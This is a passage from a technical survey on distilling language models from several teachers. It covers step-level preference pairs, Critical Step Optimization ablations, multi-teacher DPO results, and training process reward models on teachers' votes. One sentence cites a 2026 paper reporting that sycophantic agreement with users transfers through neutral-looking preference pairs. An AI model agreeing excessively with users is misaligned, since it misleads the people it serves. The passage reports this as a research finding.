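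The next table shows what happened when Li, Zeng and colleagues removed parts of CSO or took the steps from other sources. They don't report the number of pairs for the last two rows.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (Claude's success, student's failure) | 671 | 49.5 |
| No scoring model, outcome checks only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Scoring model only, no outcome checks | 4,126 | 43.6 |
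| Claude's success, Claude's failure | – | 46.6 |
| Student's success, student's failure | – | 42.7 |

Training on six times as many unchecked pairs produced a worse student. Some of the discarded pairs were probably good, since the student could have failed later for another reason, but removing them did no visible harm. The scoring model barely affected accuracy and was mainly useful for reducing the number of branches the student had to run.

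The comparison of sources supports using the student's own mistakes as the rejected examples, although using Claude's failures instead led to only three fewer correct answers. The comparison is harder to reconcile with Lai and colleagues' finding that their student learned slightly more from its own corrected steps than from GPT-4's. The difference may come from the tasks. A student that can solve a mathematics problem on a retry has a good step of its own to learn from. On a long search task, the student's occasional success may be mostly luck, and Claude may propose actions the student would rarely try.

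Other settings mattered less. Three alternatives per step gave 46.6% on GAIA, while five and seven both gave 49.6%. Changing the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.60 gave 48.5%. (Li, Zeng and colleagues report slightly fewer candidates with the new thresholds, which is odd, because any step that meets the original thresholds also meets these.)

Using GPT-4.1 instead of Claude to score the steps lowered accuracy on GAIA's easiest level from 61.5% to 53.3%. The outcome check can't fully make up for a poor scoring model, because it isn't applied to the steps that the model discards. But removing the scoring model lowered accuracy by only one point on the full set, and the easiest level has just 39 questions, so part of the 8.2-point drop there may be due to chance.

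### What the reported cost leaves out

Li, Zeng and colleagues report that each round of step-level DPO uses 141 million tokens and each round of CSO uses 168 million, or 19% more. Both figures exclude the student's original attempts, which the two methods share. The breakdown for CSO lists scoring and branch rollouts, but not the sampling of Claude's five alternatives at every step.

That omission could be large. The comparison assumes 123,000 tasks and an average trajectory of 1,381 tokens. If half the attempts fail and Claude's actions are about as long as the student's, the alternatives alone come to $61{,}500 \times 5 \times 1{,}381 \approx 425$ million tokens, two and a half times the reported total. This estimate is rough because the failure rate on the training tasks is a guess, and the total excludes the prefixes that Claude has to read. These tokens also come from the outside teacher,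 whereas the student writes the branch rollouts on the developer's own hardware.

### Extending the method to several teachers

No published experiment has tested CSO with several teachers that disagree, so this extension is an inference from how CSO works. A developer could ask each of three teachers for one or two alternative steps, instead of asking one teacher for five, and group the proposals by their effect, as in the procedure for building pairs. The student would then continue several times from one step in each group and several times from its own original step.

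| Which steps usually lead to success? | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| One teacher's step only | Choose it and reject the student's step |
| Steps from several teachers, but not the student's | Treat them all as good and reject the student's step |
| All of them, including the student's | Skip the prefix |
| None of them | Try an earlier step or let a teacher finish |

When several teachers' steps succeed, there is no need to choose the best one. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) trains a model by contrasting all the successful branches from one state with the failed ones, without ranking the successful ones against each other.

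Many prefixes will produce no pair. *Skill or Skip?* trains an agent to decide when to use a stored skill. Branching at every point where the agent had used a skill yielded far fewer usable pairs per game than branching at random, because using the skill and skipping it often led to the same result. Disagreement between teachers could be a better guide to where to branch, but nobody has tested this for CSO.

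With three teachers' steps, the student's own step and four continuations of each, a disputed prefix needs 16 student runs.

Whether the extra teachers would help depends on whether they correct different mistakes. In separate runs on GAIA's easiest level, CSO raised the student from 46.2% to 53.8% with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B and 61.5% with Claude. These scores don't show whether the teachers fixed the same steps. A developer could find out before training by counting how many failed trajectories each teacher can repair and how many only one can.

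### Admitting only the teachers that know the answer

Checking the teachers instead of their steps takes less work. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Multi-Teacher Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (MT-SDPO). Its three teachers are specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics, each trained from the same base model as the student. They are not frontier models, and the method doesn't compare single steps.

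Before training, every teacher answers each of 1,953 multiple-choice questions once, and a program records which answers are right. When the student later gets a question wrong, only the teachers that answered it correctly may comment on the student's attempt. A filter removes comments that give away the answer. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads the remaining comments and a correct attempt by the student, if there is one. The student learns to match this copy's token probabilities.

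The specialist in a question's subject was right on only 52.9% of the questions. At least one of the three teachers was right on 65.7%, so no teacher could help with the other 34.3%. With Qwen3-8B as the student, MT-SDPO reached an average accuracy of 67.1% across the three subjects. When all three teachers could comment whether or not they had been right, the average was 60.6%, below the student's 62.5% before this stage.

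The overall results are much less favorable. The table gives average accuracy for all five students. The student in the last column trains by reinforcement learning with the same answer checker but no teachers.

| Student | Before | Teacher chosen by subject | MT-SDPO | No teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
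| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.4 | 59.9 | 62.0 | 46.7 |

MT-SDPO improved the average for only two of the five students, and reinforcement learning without teachers did better for four. A developer with a reliable answer checker should therefore try training without teachers before paying for several. MT-SDPO did give more balanced results with Qwen3-8B, where its accuracy in the weakest subject was 64.1%, compared with 54.9% for reinforcement learning.

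He, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't prove a teacher's competence. It tests one answer, not the comment the teacher writes later, and a guess on a four-option question passes one time in four.

Solving a problem from the start also differs from continuing someone else's work. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trained a teacher by reinforcement learning to solve problems from the start. The teacher's accuracy at continuing a student's unfinished solution rose by only 0.50 points, to 54.15%. Training on students' unfinished solutions raised it to 56.70%.

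When teachers disagree on a step, it makes more sense to test each teacher from the prefix where they disagree. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) has the teacher finish the student's solution and uses the teacher's guidance only if that solution reaches the right answer. The student doesn't train on the finished solution. A developer could use this test to decide which teachers to consult at a prefix, then compare those teachers' steps by having the student finish the solution from each one.

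### Right answers from wrong steps

A good outcome doesn't guarantee that every step was good. Suppose two teachers simplify 16/64. One divides the top and bottom by 16, and the other crosses out the 6s. Both get 1/4, so checking the answer can't show which method is valid. The same check would reveal the error with 36/64, where crossing out the 6s gives 3/4 instead of 9/16.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* and report many such cases in the output of a 4B model. They use the term "miracle step" for a sudden jump from a failing derivation to the correct result. They suspect that the model often remembers the answer from earlier training. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where its solutions had contained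 miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had been unsound in other ways.

Memorized answers are a serious problem for branch rollouts, because a student that already knows the answer can succeed after either teacher's step. Using new problems, or changing the numbers in old ones, reduces the risk.

Stronger models also reach right answers by unsound reasoning. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 correct solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 26 by Claude 4 Sonnet. They had chosen questions on which every correct answer from their 4B model came from unsound reasoning, so these rates are not typical, and newer models may do better.

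Passing tests can hide poor work by coding agents too. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs that had passed the tests for real software issues and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", which involve problems such as repeated blind retries or missing verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The paper's score partly measures how closely a run resembles other successful runs, so it may penalize a sound but unusual approach.

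Wasted steps are even more common when agents operate ordinary computer programs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a deviation or a loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs. Most of these detours probably did little harm, but a student trained to imitate every step of a successful run would learn the detours too.

Branch rollouts are less exposed to this problem than methods that reward whole successful trajectories, because they compare two steps from the same prefix. They still can't detect a bad step that the student always repairs. A judge model can also examine the reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score solutions against a problem-specific rubric, and using its scores as the reward reduced miracle steps by 71%.

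### Tasks without a checkable answer

For a business plan or a piece of advice, there may be no known answer and no test to run. A program can still check parts of the work, such as whether the figures add up, but those parts may not be what the teachers disagree about. Branching is also impractical if an action can't be undone. For example, an agent can't go back to before it sent an email unless it is working in a simulation.

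In these cases, a developer has to rely on judges, votes or the teachers' records on similar tasks. The resulting pairs can still be useful. In CSO's experiments, the pairs without outcome checks gave more than half of the full method's gain on GAIA. But GAIA's questions have clear answers, and the judge may be less reliable on tasks without them.

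## What have preference pairs drawn from several models achieved?

Most published preference pairs drawn from several models compare whole answers, not single steps. They are still useful evidence about step-level pairs, because both kinds depend on which text is better and what the student learns from the difference.

### Several models answer and a judge ranks them

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later datasets. It used a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and four models chosen at random answered each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The scores yielded about 340,000 preference pairs. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers.

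GPT-4's labels were about as reliable as one person's. On 400 pairs, it agreed with each of three human annotators about 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other slightly less often. (They could also declare a tie, so chance agreement is 33%.)

Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on these scores and some older datasets, then used it to train a 13B chat model by reinforcement learning. The chat model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

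Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FuseChat-3.0*, went further in separating style from quality. They sampled several answers from each of four large open teacher models and always took both answers in a pair from the same teacher. For mathematics and code, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one incorrect. For other prompts, a reward model picked the teacher's best and worst answers. A student trained on such pairs can't lower its loss by learning to favour one teacher's style over another's.

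Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.5 on 14 benchmarks before training, 43.2 after fine-tuning on the teachers' best answers, and 47.3 after DPO. About three quarters of the gain from DPO came from two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On the other 12, DPO added just over one point on average.

It is also unclear how much the same-teacher rule contributed. Yang, Wan and colleagues support the rule by comparing their student with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers paired answers from different models. But Tülu 3 also differed in its training data, judge and training process.

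A student may not need the teachers. *Skill Weaving* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used simple rules to sort Llama-3.1-8B's own answers into helpful and harmful ones, then trained the model on them by DPO. The trained model beat multi-teacher methods, including FuseChat-3.0, in three of four areas. However, it switches between separately trained modules for different kinds of task, while FuseChat-3.0 uses one set of parameters for everything.

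### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used no judge in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two small models from the same family answer each prompt, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Their student was an 8B model that had completed the first stage of Tülu 3's training. The table gives its average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average |
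|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, from many strong models with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |

The best of these pairs worked as well as Tülu 3's, although the chosen answers came from a model no better than the student. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. If GPT-4o was right where it disagreed, almost a fifth of the labels favored the worse answer without doing visible harm.

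The preferred answers still have to differ from the rejected ones in the right direction on average. Geng and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference between paired answers and went far past the examples. Pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1.

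They also prove a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a vector of parameters. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student to the true parameters. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1. The part of this difference that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both are worse than the student. With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student is very likely to improve if

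$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers also points towards the student's existing errors. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, the left side is 0.128, so $N$ has to be below about 0.21. If the teachers' errors have nothing to do with the student's, $N$ is close to zero. Wrong labels are therefore tolerable when they are scattered, but harmful when they reinforce a mistake the student already makes.

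Training a student on preference pairs from two frontier models could make it worse. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Larger quality gaps between the paired models generally helped, up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o. But preferring the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than no preference training. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, DPO trains it to avoid good behavior.

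Two frontier teachers' next steps could easily fit that description. It would be safer to take the rejected step from the student itself, as Critical Step Optimization does.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes the method at a larger scale. Further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of text over a much weaker answer improved it. For the 32B reasoning model, DPO raised the score on AIME 2025 from 66.2% to 70.7% and on a coding benchmark from 75.8% to 81.9%, but lowered scores on two tests of following precise instructions by about three points each.

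Geng and Lambert (2026) describe a mixed recipe in their talk about this work, *Research in the Wild*. The team forced weak models into the pool that the judge ranked, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs labeled by model size. They also list problems that the original research had not covered. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and a preference for longer answers caused trouble. The model that was better after fine-tuning was not always better after DPO, which fits the earlier results on mixtures of teachers.

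### When one teacher usually wins

Always choosing the larger model's answer has a cost that the size rule's accuracy hides. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that every difference in habit between the two models becomes a clue to the label. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers has some feature, such as bullet points, and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's answers has it. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

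$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model's answer is always preferred, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't make this rule less accurate. With a large pool of models and a judge that ignores style, the model that uses bullet points more often wins some pairs and loses others, so bullet points become a weaker clue to which answer is preferred.

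Curci and colleagues took a dataset with answers from many models and a judge's labels, then made versions in which a single pair of models rewrote all the answers. A 1B Olmo student gained 4.80 points on average from the original dataset but lost 0.14 points with the single-pair versions, averaged over several pairs. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same single-pair version and also did worse with it than with the original.

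The original dataset had both more models and a judge, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered. But adding more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most students. It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had such good results with single pairs, since the two groups used different students, models and benchmarks.

The same shortcut is possible with pairs made from teachers' disagreements. In the earlier example with 90% and 80% accuracy and independent errors, the better teacher was correct in 69% of disputes. If the developer picks the winners by checking outcomes, a student that only recognizes this teacher's style can predict 69% of the labels. If the developer always sides with the better teacher, style predicts every label, and the student could learn to write like that teacher without learning why its steps are better. Rewriting both steps in the student's style,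 or pairing steps from the same source, would make style less predictive of the label.

Preference pairs may transfer more than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) is, as its title states, about excessive agreement with users passing through neutral-looking pairs.

### Three frontier teachers debate with a student

Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025), in *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, come closest to training on the disagreements of frontier teachers. Their teachers were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their main student was Mistral-7B-Instruct. All of these models are now old, but the combination of three companies' models is still rare. The method, Debate and Reflect, works as follows:

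1. The three teachers and the student answer the same question.
2. A program compares their answers with the known answer.
3. Each model that was wrong sees the right answer and writes a reflection on its mistake. Each model that was right writes feedback for those that were wrong.
4. All four read the answers, reflections and feedback, and answer again.
5. The debate ends when they agree, or after four rounds.

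The student trains first by SFT on the correct replies, with only the question as the prompt, and then by DPO. All four models receive the same prompt in a given round, so a correct reply and an incorrect reply from that round can form a preference pair. After the first round, the prompt also contains material from earlier in the debate.

The tests cover the MATH benchmark and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

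| Training | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.49 | 18.46 | 48.95 | 8.02 | 23.98 |
| SFT on GPT-4o | 27.80 | 28.63 | 62.34 | 16.92 | 33.92 |
| SFT on Claude 3.5 | 30.73 | 30.77 | 62.76 | 16.56 | 35.21 |
| SFT on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.85 | 24.92 | 60.67 | 15.86 | 31.83 |
| SFT on the debates | 32.68 | 29.23 | 64.44 | 17.64 | 36.00 |
| SFT on the debates, then DPO | 33.17 | 34.77 | 67.36 | 17.32 | 38.16 |

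Gemini was the most accurate of the three teachers in computer science, but its student scored lowest there. Here too, a teacher's own score poorly predicted its value as a teacher.

### What did the pairs, the debate and the extra teachers contribute?

The effect of the pairs is the easiest to isolate, because the last two rows of the table use the same debates. DPO raised the average by 2.16 points, but that average gives the 205 computer science questions as much weight as the 5,000 MATH problems. After DPO, the student answered 1 more question correctly in computer science, 18 more in physics and 7 more in biology, but 16 fewer in MATH. Most of the rise in the average comes from the 18 physics questions, and some of that could be chance.

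A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, improved on all four tests after DPO, which strengthens the case for the pairs. Its MATH score rose from 45.78% before training to 47.06% after SFT and 48.02% after DPO, a gain of 48 problems over SFT. It gained five questions on each of the other three tests. The MATH debates had involved Mistral, so Llama benefited from pairs that contained another student's mistakes.

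Zhou and colleagues suggest that Mistral was too weak to learn more about MATH. They also trained it for MATH with one pass through the pairs instead of three and a learning rate five times lower, so the small drop may mean little.

To measure the value of the debate, they removed the reflections and the teachers' feedback from the training data and tested the student on physics, letting it review its first answer before giving a final one. It scored 31.38%, compared with 36.92% when trained on the full data. The student trained on the full data scored 34.77% when it couldn't review its answer. These results suggest that the written criticism helped, but perhaps mainly by teaching the student to review its own work.

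The value of having three teachers instead of one is the least certain. SFT on the debates beat SFT on Claude's solutions by 0.79 points but did worse in physics. The lead can't be attributed to the extra teachers, because the debates also added the exchange of criticism and probably more examples per question. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues would have needed one run in which Claude alone debated the student and another in which all three teachers answered without debating.

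They also didn't apply DPO to any of the students trained with only one teacher. In the *daDPO* experiment described in the first section, pairs built with a single teacher added about 7 points on a chat benchmark. Pairing Claude's right answers with the student's wrong ones might have worked as well as the debate.

### How close is this to step-level disagreement?

Debate and Reflect creates a preference pair only where one model was right and another was wrong, so disagreement does trigger the pairs. But the student, Mistral, is one of the four debaters, and it was wrong about most physics questions. As a result, 86% of the physics debates went to a second round, and disagreement filtered out few questions.

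Many of the disagreements were also between a teacher and the student. If the models were as accurate on the training questions as on the test, the three teachers together would have given about 0.71 wrong replies per physics question in the first round, and the student about 0.82. So slightly less than half of the wrong replies would have come from teachers, and the student might never have made those mistakes itself.

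Zhou and colleagues used known answers to choose the winner of every pair, so the experiment doesn't test whether a vote among the teachers or a separate judge could have settled their disagreements. The known answers also affected the later rounds, because models that had been wrong saw them before writing their reflections. By the second round, the prompt usually contained the solution or strong hints about it. Pairs from that round partly teach the student to use other models' advice, which it doesn't have when tested alone. First-round pairs are cleaner, but Zhou and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

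The largest difference is that each reply in these debates is a complete solution rather than a single step, so rejecting it also penalizes its correct steps. Step-DPO was designed to avoid this problem, but nobody has applied it to these debates.

### Other ways to learn from a debate

*MAGDi* (2024) earlier trained students on discussions among several teachers. It records a discussion as a graph in which each node is one teacher's reasoning in one round. The student trains together with a small neural network that processes the graph, and learns from both right and wrong answers. The student doesn't take part in the discussion and receives no written feedback.

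When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral on their own debates with MAGDi's official code, the model averaged 27.15, below all three single-teacher students and almost 9 points below plain SFT on the same debates. They kept MAGDi's original settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Still, a developer who has paid for several teachers' discussions should compare any elaborate training method with plain SFT first.

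*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works with single steps, but its main experiments use five copies of one open model instead of several frontier teachers. The copies debate for up to three rounds. In the most complex version, a scoring model learns to rank a step that fits the final consensus above steps from the other copies' solutions, and its scores then guide reinforcement learning. The compared steps don't have to follow the same prefix, so they are not preference pairs in the sense used here.

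With Qwen3-32B as the debater, this version raised Qwen3-8B's score on grade-school arithmetic from 88.2% to 89.1% and Gemma-7B's from 51.1% to 63.1%. Simpler training on the debaters' correct solutions raised Gemma-7B's score slightly more, to 66.3%, when the data included several different solutions per problem.

Luo and colleagues also tried five different open models as debaters. This improved Qwen3-1.7B by about 0.5 points and Gemma-7B by 1.9 to 2.7 points, depending on the training method. They conclude that different teachers can provide complementary information, but their results give little support to this, because five copies of Qwen3-32B had improved Gemma by 12 to 15 points. Replacing copies of a good teacher with different models therefore doesn't guarantee a better student. The comparison doesn't prove that variety did harm, because some models in the mixed group may have been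 weaker teachers.

### Does any system combine all three features?

No published system appears to. The table shows which of the features the nearest ones have.

| System | Several frontier teachers | Disagreement as the trigger | Pairs at single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and Reflect | Yes | Yes, often with the student | No, whole replies |
| Agentic-DPO | No, one expert | Yes, between expert and student | Yes |
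| Critical Step Optimization | No, one frontier teacher | No | Yes |
| CoRD | No, three open models | No | No, it selects steps but builds no pairs |
| AgentArk | No, copies of one open model | No | No, it compares steps to train a scoring model |

Debate and Reflect would need the fewest changes. A developer could take the student's wrong replies from the first round and build single-step pairs at the first mistake in each, using the branch rollouts described earlier. Repeating this with only the best teacher and the same number of pairs would show whether the other two teachers were worth paying for.

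## Can the teachers' verdicts train a process reward model?

With direct DPO, each disagreement yields a preference pair that covers only two specific steps after one prefix. If the updated student writes a different step after that prefix, the developer has to consult the teachers again. Alternatively, the developer can train a process reward model (PRM) on the teachers' verdicts on individual steps, then run it on their own hardware to score whatever the student writes next. The PRM can choose among the student's steps while the student solves a problem, rank steps for new preference pairs, or provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

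### Losses for verdicts and for pairs

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the PRM is a classifier, and the loss compares its probability $p_t$ for step $t$ with a label $y_t$, which is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, sum over the steps of a solution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_t \Big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \Big]$$

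If the PRM gives a step 80%, the loss is 0.22 when the step is right and 1.61 when it is wrong.

The sum normally stops at the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a step that correctly continues from a wrong number counts as right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a PRM as predicting where the first mistake is. If the PRM gives three steps 90%, 80% and 30% chances of being correct, the chance that the third step is the first mistake is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 50\%$, and the chance of no mistake is about 22%. Maximizing the log probability of the labeled position is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy above.

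A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a step is right given several teachers' votes. It can go into the same cross-entropy formula, which is then lowest when $p_t = y_t$. Another option is the squared error, $\sum_t (p_t - y_t)^2$, which is lowest at the same point but penalizes confident mistakes less. If the label is 1 and the PRM outputs 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6.

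For a pair of steps after the same prefix $x$, the developer can apply the Bradley–Terry model from the first section to the PRM's raw score $s$, before its conversion into a probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Adding the same number to both scores leaves this loss unchanged. A PRM trained only on pairs therefore learns which step is better, but not whether either is good enough to keep. Verdicts on single steps are more useful if the PRM must reject steps.

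### How much should each vote count?

Suppose a teacher with 90% accuracy says a step is right, and two teachers with 80% accuracy say it is wrong. If right and wrong steps are equally common and the teachers' errors are independent, each verdict multiplies the odds that the step is right by $a/(1-a)$ or its inverse, where $a$ is the teacher's accuracy:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = 1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{9}{16}$$

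The probability that the step is right is $9/25 = 36\%$. Counting the votes equally gives 33%, so the weights hardly matter here. They matter more when the better teacher and one of the weaker ones both call the step right. The step is then 90% likely to be right, as calculated earlier, while an equal count gives 67%. A right-or-wrong label would be the same with either method, but weighting the votes would raise a soft label from 0.67 to 0.90.

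The result also depends on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time, with the same two-to-one vote against the step.

| Change | Probability that the step is right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| The better teacher is 95% accurate | 54% |
| 70% of all steps are right | 57% |
| The weaker teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.47 | 59% |
| The weaker teachers are 70% accurate | 62% |

Each of these changes reverses the label. The correlation of 0.47 comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which measured it as an average between models from different companies, using their final answers rather than verdicts on steps.

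A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of error a judge makes. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in solutions to scientific and logical problems. When a solution contained a mistake, GPT-5.5 flagged an earlier, correct step 41.7% of the time and missed the mistake 18.1% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, both figures were about 24%. Qwen's 72B PRM flagged an earlier, correct step only 16.6% of the time but missed 56.7% of the mistakes. If a judge often flags correct steps, its objections should count for less than its approvals. Suppose the better teacher in the example approves 85% of right steps and only 5% of wrong ones. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but its approval multiplies the odds that a step is right by 17 instead of 9, which makes the step slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

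Estimating these rates requires a sample of steps with known labels from the same kind of task. A score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%, so the 36% in the example could be anything from a quarter to a half. With a small sample, equal weights may work just as well.

Developers who count votes equally can save calls by asking two teachers first and a third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Liu used a similar rule with two models and then four. On 500 competition problems, the rule was as accurate as always asking four models and averaged 2.2 calls per problem.

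### People, continuations or judges

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K. To collect them, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. A large PRM replaced the human labelers in that simulation, so the simulation was also an early case of one model's verdicts training another.

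Math-Shepherd labeled steps using a model's continuations instead of human annotators. A 7B model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as right if at least one attempt reached the known answer. These labels measure the chance of success from that point, which is not quite the same as correctness. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the step is labeled right 57% of the time and wrong 43% of the time, whether it is a mistake or a correct step in a hard problem.

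The third source is a model that reads each step and judges it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7B PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen team to compare all three sources. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks.

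| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The judge and the continuations were used to label the same solutions, so the second and third rows give the fairest comparison. The human labels were for different solutions and covered only one set of competition problems, yet the PRM trained on them was the best at finding mistakes in solutions to harder problems.

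In the best-of-eight test, the first three rows rank in reverse order, and none of the PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test rewards right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. On solutions with a right answer but a flawed step, the PRM trained on human labels found the flaw 38.2% of the time on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data only 3.8%. A developer who wants a PRM to settle disputes about steps should therefore test how well it judges individual steps.

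### Keeping only what two sources agree on

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge's labels and the continuation labels placed the first mistake at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on this smaller set clearly beat the one trained on all the continuation labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

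They used the same filter to train their final PRMs, which scored 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B) on ProcessBench. The judge that helped filter the data scored only 61.2 when prompted to find mistakes itself, so a PRM can become better than one of its teachers. The 7B version was also slightly better than a majority vote at choosing solutions, 67.6% against 66.2%. As in the Donkey study, filtering for agreement produced a smaller but more useful dataset.

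In another experiment, they filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and compared right-or-wrong labels with soft ones. The two types did about equally well before filtering, but right-or-wrong labels did much better afterwards. This is only a weak argument against soft labels from teachers' votes, because the soft labels in this experiment were success rates over eight continuations. Those rates are low for correct steps in hard problems, whereas a vote estimates whether the step itself is right. They also describe using squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for right-or-wrong ones, so the choice of loss may have contributed to the gap.

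Agreement is only meaningful if the sources define a mistake the same way. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the solution is still valid. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its gap on ProcessBench to this difference but doesn't test the explanation. A checker can also reject a sound step. In one case, the step's translation into Lean referred to a theorem in a form that the software didn't accept.

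The labels are also more reliable for some types of step than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) had QwQ-32B label the steps of a model that searches for information before answering. People agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. A frontier model agreed closely with the labels on steps that gave an answer (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), moderately on searches (0.52), and hardly at all on the reasoning in between (0.12). For code testing, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people corrected 46 of 450 step labels.

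### Claude and a PRM judge the same steps

Zhang and colleagues discarded disputed solutions. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead counted a step as right only if both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen's 7B PRM approved it. The steps came from a 14B student's wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

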